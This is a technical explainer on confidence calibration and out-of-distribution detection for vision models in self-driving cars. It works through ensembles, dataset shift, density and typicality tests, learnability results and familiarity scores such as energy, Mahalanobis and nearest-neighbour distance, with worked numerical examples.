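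Detectors can also miss objects altogether. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence, so a calibration error measured only on the detector's boxes leaves that pedestrian out. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the highest class probabilities looked fairly well calibrated, but the others did not. Scoring only the detections, whether right or wrong, had hidden errors in the probability assigned to "background".

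Several groups have tried to make the measurement more informative. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) sorts detections by the position and size of the box as well as by confidence, and calls the resulting measure D-ECE. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, that were equally good at finding medium-sized objects. FCOS was better calibrated on those objects but about the same as RetinaNet on small ones, which a single figure for all sizes would not show.

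It isn't clear that special training improves calibration. Cal-DETR is a detector trained with an extra loss term for that purpose. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues fixed several faults in the usual way of testing, then found that isotonic regression, an ordinary correction applied after training, beat Cal-DETR by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy.

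Knowing whether the road ahead is empty may matter most for driving, but detectors do not report this directly. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used the confidence scores of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, to estimate whether a region of the image was free of objects. For regions of one size, the ECE was 0.99, close to the worst possible value of 1. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling, which also adds an adjustable offset, reduced it to 0.002. But the correction worked only for the region size used to fit it, and for other sizes the error returned to about its original level.

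### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, comes from ambiguity in the input, as in the blurred crop at dusk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data. Many different sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, and they may give different answers on an input like the patio umbrella. More examples of umbrellas would reduce this uncertainty.

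A single softmax value cannot separate a model's confidence from its familiarity with an input, but a group of networks can help. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes training several networks with a proper scoring rule, each from a different random start, and averaging their probabilities. Engineers can also measure how much the networks disagree.

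Suppose four networks classify a crop as either pedestrian or cyclist. On the blurred crop, each gives a pedestrian probability of 0.5. On a strange crop, two of them give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is 0.5 both times. To tell these cases apart, engineers can use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' H

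For the blurred crop, both terms are 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. For the strange crop, the average still has an entropy of 0.69, but each network's entropy is only 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. The disagreement comes from comparing the outputs of several frozen networks, and no single network computes it.

Disagreement is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty because all the networks learn from the same examples. If those examples contain nothing like a patio umbrella, all the networks may label one a pedestrian, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the label is reliable. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to run the model, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger group.

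### Calibration on shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well classifiers stay calibrated when the inputs change. They trained classifiers on clean images, fitted the temperature on clean withheld images, then measured ECE on images altered with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table shows the median ECE across the altered versions of each dataset and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

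| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but its benefit shrank as the distortion grew. The ensemble stayed better calibrated, though not perfectly. On a different task, predicting clicks on adverts, temperature scaling made calibration worse when some of the inputs were scrambled, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the uncorrected network.

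Engineers cannot use a single temperature fitted on clean images to predict how much accuracy will fall on other images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on satellite images with heavy cloud added, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

Temperature scaling can worsen an underconfident model's calibration on distorted images. Hekler and colleagues found that, without temperature scaling, such models often became better calibrated on these images because distortion lowered their accuracy more than their confidence. Temperature scaling had already raised confidence to match accuracy on clean images, so the same relative drop in accuracy left the corrected model overconfident. For EVA, at the strongest distortion, the ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

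Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes in images that models encounter in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as a new scanner in a hospital or photographs from a new location. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the withheld data used to fit the correction. But methods that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones, so engineers may have to choose which matters more.

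Roschewitz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members. One reason is that averaging tends to lower confidence while improving accuracy, so the average of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. In their own experiments on shifted images, correcting each network's confidence before averaging worked better than correcting the average.

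### High confidence far from the data

For many networks, no temperature can correct the confidence on some inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from weighted sums and ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

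Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the logit for class k is

zₖ = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls further ahead as α grows, and its softmax value approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, unless two classes have identical vₖ. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that α has to be larger. No cut-off on the softmax value, whether for catching errors or unfamiliar inputs, can exclude these cases.

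The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have an upper limit. Within that limit, the problem is less severe but still occurs. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and showed it house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. Its confidence was 0.83 on random noise and reached 1.00 on noise adjusted to raise it.

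They then added noise images to the training set, with a loss that pushed the network to give all ten classes equal probability on those images. Average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise, the lowest possible value, and to 0.26 on house numbers, while accuracy on the original task did not drop. But it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. Training on noise therefore did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, which a car is likely to encounter.

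Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem entirely. They proved that networks whose units respond only near stored examples give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. A related method, the Gaussian process, also becomes less certain away from its reference examples, but later results with it are mixed. Ovadia and colleagues used one as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and found it no better than other methods that modify only the last layer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, applying one to the features of satellite images roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. Both Gaussian processes measure distance between features, so they can't help if the network gives an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one.

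An ensemble offers partial protection against overconfidence far from the data. Each ReLU network in it assigns some class a probability close to 1 there, but the networks may predict different classes. If three of five predict "pedestrian" and two predict "cyclist", the average confidence in "pedestrian" is about 0.6. If all five predict the same class, the average is still close to 1.

### One model, several calibration errors

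The same model's calibration error can vary widely between collections of images, even when the images aren't distorted or bizarre. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the ECE of a model that matches images to text, used without further training, ranged from 0.016 on one collection to 0.091 on another.

A classifier can lose its calibration when only the proportions of familiar inputs change. Suppose a pedestrian classifier gives every crop a confidence of 0.90, and is right on 95% of daytime crops and 70% of nighttime crops. If 80% of the crops come from daytime, it is right on 90% overall and perfectly calibrated. If half of the crops come from nighttime in winter, it is right on only 82.5%, and its ECE is 0.075, although its weights and its accuracy in each condition are unchanged.

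A calibration figure therefore describes a model on a particular data distribution. In the proposal with the trusted backup controller, the gate is supposed to keep the model within the distribution on which engineers measured its calibration. But a gate that examines one frame at a time would accept every crop in this example, because night-time crops are familiar too. Engineers could measure calibration separately by day and at night, so that the balance between them no longer matters. Each figure would still depend on the mix of weather, streets and people in its data.

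## What it means for an input to be in the training distribution

Engineers call a frame in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A distribution gives the probability of every possible group of frames. Nobody can write down this distribution for street scenes, so engineers can only compare a new frame with a finite sample, the training set.

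Saying that a frame is in the training distribution can mean that it came from the same source as the training data, that this source could have produced it, that it lies where the source's probability density is highest, or that it is typical of what the source produces. The same frame can meet some of these criteria but not others.

### Same source, or merely possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, define the task by source. In operation, inputs come from a mixture

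(1 − α) × ID distribution + α × OOD distribution

where α is the share of OOD inputs. Each input has a hidden label that records which distribution produced it, and the detector has to guess this label.

Measured error rates rely on this definition. If a model makes no errors on n test frames, the bound of about 3/n on its error rate applies to new frames drawn independently from the same source. But the pixels may not reveal a frame's source, since a simulator and a real camera could produce identical frames. In the proposal to train models only in simulation, every frame from the road is OOD by this definition because it comes from a different source, however realistic the simulator is. The gate can only check whether a frame resembles the training data, so engineers need a separate argument that the measured error rate applies to frames that pass.

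One definition counts an input as in the distribution if the source could have produced it, meaning that the input lies in the distribution's support. A point is in the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has nonzero probability. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the value 3 is outside the support. But the support of a Gaussian distribution includes every real number, even 50 for a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), which produces a value above 50 with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. If camera noise is Gaussian, every image is in the support, so this test rejects nothing.

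### Density and typicality

A natural test is to reject frames where the training distribution's density, or probability per unit of volume, is low. This works well for a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, N(0,1), because most samples fall near the peak at 0. But in a high-dimensional normal distribution, most samples fall far from the peak.

Take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, and suppose each pixel's brightness, measured in standard deviations from mid-grey, is an independent draw from N(0,1). The image is a point in 10,000 dimensions. At distance r from the all-grey image, the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which is highest at r = 0. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹⁹, so the probability of landing in the shell is proportional to

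r⁹⁹⁹⁹ × exp(−r²/2)

Suppose a source generates 10,000-pixel images by drawing each pixel's deviation from mid-grey independently from a standard normal distribution. An image's distance r from the all-grey image then has a density proportional to r⁹⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2). The logarithm of this density has slope 9999/r − r, so the density peaks at r = √9999, almost exactly 100. Nearly all samples lie at distances between 97 and 103, and the chance that a sample falls within 90 of the all-grey image is less than one in 10⁴⁴. However, the probability density of the all-grey image itself is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of any single image at distance 100. A density test would therefore rate the all-grey image as the most familiar, although this source would practically never produce anything like it.

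Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected a similar effect in networks that estimate the density of images. One such network, Glow, gives photographs of house numbers a higher density than the animals and vehicles it was trained on, but never generates anything that looks like a house number. They proposed testing for typicality instead. An input x is typical if

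|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where p is the density, H is the average of −ln p over the distribution, and ε is a tolerance. For the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, the left side simplifies to ½|r² − 10,000|. A tolerance of 140 accepts about 95% of samples, all of them between 98.6 and 101.4 from the centre.

| Point | Distance from centre | ln density, relative to centre | In the support? | Typical, with ε = 140? |
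|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values 0 (the all-grey image) | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| A sample at distance 100 | 100 | −5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| One value of 100, the rest 0 | 100 | −5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| All values 2 | 200 | −20,000 | Yes | No |

The point with a single value of 100 passes the test because its distance from the origin is typical, although N(0,1) essentially never produces a value of 100. A test that looked at each value separately would reject it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that different notions of typicality can give very different results and that the choice between them can be arbitrary. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions whose components are independent. A street scene is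 not such a case, because its pixels depend on one another.

It is also unclear how much typicality explains. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the high densities of unfamiliar images to errors in the networks' estimates. The Gaussian example shows that a point can have high density without being typical, even when the density is exactly right, but it can't show which explanation fits Glow.

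Another weakness of density is that it depends on the units. Suppose brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all values have equal density. If engineers store y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y). An image with brightness 0.1 now has nine times the density of one with brightness 0.9, although neither the images nor their probabilities have changed.

### Why one frame does not settle its own origin

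Suppose the familiar data come from N(0,1) and a detector receives the value x = 1. If the OOD inputs come from N(2,1), x = 1 is equally likely under both distributions, because it lies halfway between their means. If the OOD inputs come from N(−2,1), x = 1 is e⁴, or about 55, times less likely under the OOD distribution than under the familiar one. Only the OOD distribution differs between the two cases.

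Bayes' rule gives the probability that the input is OOD:

P(OOD | x) = α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)]

If half of all inputs are OOD, the probability that the input is OOD is 50% with N(2,1) as the alternative and 1.8% with N(−2,1). The calculation depends on the ratio p_out/p_in. Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs this ratio, and that in general p_in alone gives no information about it. The ratio is also unaffected by a change of units, which multiplies both densities by the same factor.

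A more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random in-distribution (ID) input as more familiar than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if ID inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), an accurate density model ranks inputs closer to 0 as more familiar and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the mean far to the left ranks smaller values as more familiar and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible for these two distributions.

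That advantage depends on knowing that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If they come from N(−2,1) instead, the inaccurate model's AUROC is 0.079, while the accurate model's is still 0.855. No score can average more than 0.855 over the two alternatives. So when engineers don't know the direction, modelling the familiar data accurately is a reasonable choice here. Li and colleagues go further. Based partly on experiments with image classifiers, they reject the whole practice of detecting OOD inputs with classifiers trained only on ID data.

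Several inputs from the same source identify it more clearly than one does. The average of 25 independent values from N(0,1) usually lies within 0.4 of 0, and the average of 25 from N(2,1) within 0.4 of 2. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same benefit when they applied their test to batches of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging only 1% of familiar batches. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more similar to CIFAR-10's, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A gate in a car often can't wait for a batch, and consecutive video frames would add little information.

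### Kinds of shift

An input can be OOD because the scenes have changed or because the classes have. A covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but leaves p(y | x), the relation between an input x and its correct label y, unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Blurred cameras, unexpected amounts of fog, or driving a car built for American roads in Britain can also cause a covariate shift. The winter rise in familiar night-time crops is a covariate shift too, even though none of the frames is strange.

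A semantic shift involves the labels. Li and colleagues use the term for inputs from classes absent from training, which the model has no way to label correctly. Hodge and colleagues use it more broadly to include concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same while p(y | x) changes. Suppose a team decides that people on electric scooters, whom it used to label as pedestrians, now count as cyclists. The old model's labels for these people are now wrong, but no familiarity score can detect this because the images haven't changed.

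The distinction matters because engineers want the system to respond differently to a covariate shift and a new class. If a pedestrian appears in light rain, they would usually prefer a correct label to an alarm. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately build classifiers whose answers don't change with such details, such as an object's position in the image. The better they succeed, the less the classifier's output reveals about a covariate shift. A new class calls for an alarm, because even a robust classifier can't produce a label it doesn't have.

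### The training distribution and the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, speeds and amounts of rain. They define it before collecting the data, and their safety claims apply only within it. The training distribution is supposed to cover this domain, but the two often differ.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not learn the sign because few training images show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings, even though the data were adequate. Hodge and colleagues count all three signs as OOD, either relative to the domain or relative to the model. By the same-source definition, the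 last two could be ordinary samples from the training distribution.

An input can also be in distribution but outside the operational design domain. If a car's training data include snow but its specification excludes driving in snow, a snowy frame is one such input, and the car should hand over control however well the classifier performs.

If a specification is written in words, engineers can check some of its conditions with a rain sensor, a clock or a map, without a learned component. These checks can't replace a familiarity score, because a dry afternoon on an approved street satisfies all of them even if an unfamiliar object, such as a closed patio umbrella, is standing at the kerb.

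### Three hard cases

Suppose one crop in 100,000 from the streets used for training shows a person carrying a ladder. That crop is ID by source, though it may have low density and look atypical. A training set of 50,000 independent crops has about a 61% chance of containing no such example. The overall error rate on withheld data still holds, because people with ladders are equally rare in that data and in use, but it provides almost no information about how often the model is wrong on them. A gate that rejects this crop raises a false alarm by the source definition, even if the engineers want such crops rejected.

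If all the training data came from dry weather, a pedestrian in snow is an example of covariate shift. The correct label is still "pedestrian", and the model may well give it. The training data are incomplete if the specification includes snow; otherwise, the system is operating outside its specified domain. In either case, the model may or may not work in snow, so some researchers prefer to ask whether an input is out-of-model-scope, meaning that this particular model doesn't perform acceptably on it.

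A rider on a horse is a new class for a classifier whose only labels are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background". The rider is neither walking nor cycling, and labeling a horse in the road "background" would be dangerous. The patio umbrella is also a new kind of object, but "background" is a correct label for it, so it counts as a covariate shift for this classifier. It would be a semantic shift for a classifier with only the labels "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The kind of shift therefore depends on the labels people chose as well as on what is in front of the camera.

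### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

In most projects, engineers have many ID examples and no representative sample of what else may turn up. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs under these conditions. They start with a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions and a set of candidate rules for labelling or rejecting inputs. Detection is learnable if one algorithm, given only ID examples, performs as close as desired to the best candidate rule once it has enough examples. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair in the collection, whatever the share of OOD inputs.

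If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable unless all the candidate rules reject exactly the same inputs. One obstacle is that the ID and OOD distributions can overlap. If the only familiar class follows N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), the best rule rejects values above 1.0 when half the inputs are OOD, above 2.1 when a tenth are, and above 4.5 when one in a thousand is. The ID examples contain no information about the share of inputs that are OOD, so they can't determine the cut-off.

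Knowing the share of out-of-distribution inputs would not be enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share. Suppose the training examples come from N(0,1) and the out-of-distribution inputs come from either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). The best score for each alternative has an AUROC of 0.921, but the two scores rank inputs in opposite orders, and the algorithm can't tell from the training examples which one to use.

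Even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable across all such pairs under these conditions:

- For every input, at least one candidate rule rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a candidate rule can accept.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

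Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that some architecture makes detection learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a crop of 24,576 numbers with 256 levels each has about 10⁵⁹¹⁸⁵ possible versions. But the result doesn't assume that similar images have similar origins, so the number of examples needed could be far more than people can collect.

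Stronger assumptions about the data help more. Suppose every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from every possible ID input. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable in this case, although the number of examples needed has a fixed limit only if the ID data lie within a bounded region. They proved similar results for non-overlapping distributions when either the ID or the OOD density is smooth enough. They also showed that without such an assumption, a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the algorithm can use any rule and any number of examples.

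These theorems rule out a universal detector that learns from ID data alone and is guaranteed to approach the best possible result on any OOD data. They still allow a useful detector for a warehouse where engineers know roughly what might appear, or a score that falls short of the best result but catches most unfamiliar frames. They also don't cover training on OOD examples, although those examples help only to the extent that they resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. They expect detection to be feasible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in content and style, and leave open how feasible it is when the two look alike.

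### A measured score and an inferred origin

Once engineers have chosen a formula and reference data, they can measure a frame's familiarity score and how unusual that score is for familiar frames. If only 4 of 999 held-out frames have a more extreme score than a new frame, a frame from the same source as the held-out frames would have a score at least this extreme about 0.5% of the time, since (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. This calculation needs no assumption about out-of-distribution inputs.

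But 0.5% is not the probability that the frame is ID, which also depends on how often OOD frames receive such scores and how common OOD frames are. Engineers can estimate how often a gate catches OOD frames by testing it on a collection of unfamiliar images, but the estimate applies only to that collection. The share of OOD frames depends on where people use the system and can change after the test.

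Suppose a gate rejects 1% of familiar frames and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 7% of the rejected frames are unfamiliar. If one frame in ten is unfamiliar, the figure for the same gate is about 90%.

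## Scores for how far an input lies from the training data

A familiarity score is a number that indicates how closely a frame resembles the training data. Before deployment, engineers fit whatever the formula requires, such as class averages or a second network. They then compute the score for familiar frames withheld from training and usually set a threshold that accepts 95% of them. In operation, the gate computes the same score for each new frame and compares it with the threshold. These steps require no unfamiliar examples, but engineers need some to test the result.

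### AUROC and FPR@95

Suppose a test set has 20 familiar frames that score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 and five unfamiliar frames that score 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 5.5 and 10.5. A higher score means more familiar. Pairing every familiar frame with every unfamiliar one gives 100 pairs, and the familiar frame has the higher score in 20 + 20 + 19 + 15 + 10 = 84 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.84.

FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar frames that the gate wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Here, a threshold of 2 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar frames. It also accepts two of the five unfamiliar frames, those scoring 5.5 and 10.5, so FPR@95 is 40%. If the frame at 5.5 had scored 1.5 instead, FPR@95 would have fallen to 20%, while the AUROC would have risen only to 0.88. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few familiar frames with the lowest scores, because they determine the threshold.

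FPR stands for "false positive rate", with "positive" meaning familiar. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) use the opposite convention in *PaRCE*, so their false positives are good frames that the score flags by mistake. Neither measure accounts for how often unfamiliar frames occur in use. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

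### Softmax and energy scores

The simplest familiarity score is the raw confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. Engineers only have to fit a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this score can rank inputs usefully even when its value is misleading. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.90.

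Raw confidence discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, called the energy:

E = −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

where zₖ are the logits and T is a temperature, which is 1 in the examples here. Lower energy means more familiar, so they use −E as the score. For the pedestrian crop with logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, −E is 4.1. If every logit were 3 lower, the raw confidence would still be 0.90, but −E would fall to 1.1.

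At T = 1, the two scores are related by

ln(raw confidence) = largest logit + E

For the crop, this is 4.0 − 4.1 = −0.1, the logarithm of 0.90. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a raw confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number, but −E was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and 7.11 for the house number.

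Energy can still fail when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. The patio umbrella in the earlier example had logits of 6, 1 and 0, so its −E is 6.0. The familiar but blurred crop at dusk had logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, so its −E is 2.0. Any energy threshold that accepts the blurred crop also accepts the umbrella. The crop's ambiguity and the umbrella's unfamiliarity both affect the logits, and energy cannot separate these effects.

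Liu and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign that an input has low probability density, and argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar examples. But the ordinary loss depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't require the energy to match the density. As a repair, they fine-tune the network with an extra penalty:

max(0, E_in − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E_out)²

Here E_in is the energy of a training example, E_out is the energy of an image unrelated to the training data, and m_in and m_out are margins that engineers choose. With m_in = −8 and m_out = −3, the pedestrian crop's energy of −4.1 adds a penalty of about 15, which pushes its energy down. An unrelated image with an energy of −6.0 adds a penalty of 9, which pushes its energy up. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, describes setting the margins from the energies of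 familiar and unfamiliar validation images. Engineers have to remeasure the classifier's error rate and calibration after fine-tuning.

### Mahalanobis distance to class means

The remaining scores compare a frame with a stored or learned description of the training data. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training set through the frozen classifier and compute two things from the features h:

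μ_c = average of h over the training examples in class c

Σ = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, with each example's own class mean

All classes share the covariance table Σ. For a new frame, the score is the smallest squared distance to any class mean:

d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose there is one class with its mean at (0, 0), and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

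2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16

The first feature has a standard deviation of 2, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so (0, 2) is four standard deviations away. If the features are Gaussian, 95% of familiar points have a squared distance below 6.0. A threshold of 6.0 accepts (2, 0), whose squared distance is 1, and rejects (0, 2), whose squared distance is 16.

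Σ⁻¹ also accounts for features that vary together. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. The second point is farther because familiar frames rarely have one feature high and the other low, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

This distance keeps information that the softmax discards. For example, suppose two equally common classes have a single feature h, with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. At h = 2, the probability of the second class is 0.9997 and the squared distance to its mean is 0. At h = 10, the probability is even closer to 1, but the squared distance is 64. The probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances to the two means, so it doesn't measure how large either one is.

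If the features in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues argue that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. Other distributions also lead to the softmax form, so the form alone doesn't show that the features are Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that they are. On three image datasets, choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

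They also shifted every pixel value in each test image by a small fixed amount, in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean. In their experiments, this separated familiar and unfamiliar images more clearly, but it requires an extra gradient calculation for every image.

### What normalising the features changes

The Mahalanobis score works well on some classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors. In SwinV2, an accurate ImageNet classifier, the lengths varied far more than they would if each class were Gaussian with the same covariance. Images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so a gate that uses this score can accept them.

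For example, suppose two classes have means of (10, 0) and (0, 10), and each feature has a variance of 25. A familiar image from the first class has an unusually long feature vector, (20, 0), so its squared distance from the class mean is 100/25 = 4. A blank image has the vector (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from either mean is 90.5/25, or about 3.6, which gives it a better score than the familiar image.

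Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

ĥ = h/‖h‖

They compute the class means and covariance from these normalised vectors and normalise each new frame's features in the same way. In the example, the familiar image moves to (1, 0), exactly in the direction of its class mean. The blank image moves to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two class directions, where few familiar images lie.

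For SwinV2, normalising lowered a measure of how far the variances of individual classes departed from the shared covariance, from 0.26 to 0.12. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar test images, it also spread these false alarms over 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. In tests on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, normalising reduced the number of sets in which the score wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images from ten to none.

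Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, normalising feature vectors to length 1 lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, though it didn't help three of them. Two of those three were trained with a recipe called augreg, and their feature lengths already roughly matched a Gaussian model. Normalising also discards any information in the length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so two frames whose features differ only in length get the same score.

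### Distance to the nearest training examples

Engineers can avoid assuming that the training features follow a particular distribution by storing the features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the normalised feature vector of every training example. They score a new frame by r_k, the distance from its normalised vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. They set the threshold to accept most of the familiar frames, typically 95%.

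For two vectors of length one at an angle θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the score depends only on the angle between them. In one experiment, FPR@95 was 61 percentage points higher when the vectors were not normalised to length one. Familiar images had longer feature vectors in that network, so their vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. Müller and Hein found that this is not true of every network.

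Kazanskii and Kasianov's neighbour-counting method is equivalent to this test because it accepts an image exactly when the N-th nearest stored vector is at most L away.

A small r_k means that the training data are dense around the frame. If n is the number of stored vectors and V(r_k) is the volume of the region within r_k of the frame, the estimated density is

k / (n × V(r_k))

The earlier examples with Gaussian distributions showed that the density of familiar data alone does not determine whether an input is OOD. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar inputs are rare, and show that a threshold on r_k then gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule with the estimated densities. However, real unfamiliar frames may be concentrated anywhere, including close to familiar ones.

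The choice of k matters for rare situations. If k is 1, a single stray or mislabelled training example can make a strange frame look familiar. If k is 50 and only 30 training crops show a person carrying a ladder, the 50th nearest neighbour of a new ladder crop must show something else, so the gate may reject a frame that closely resembles 30 training examples. Sun and colleagues used validation to choose a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

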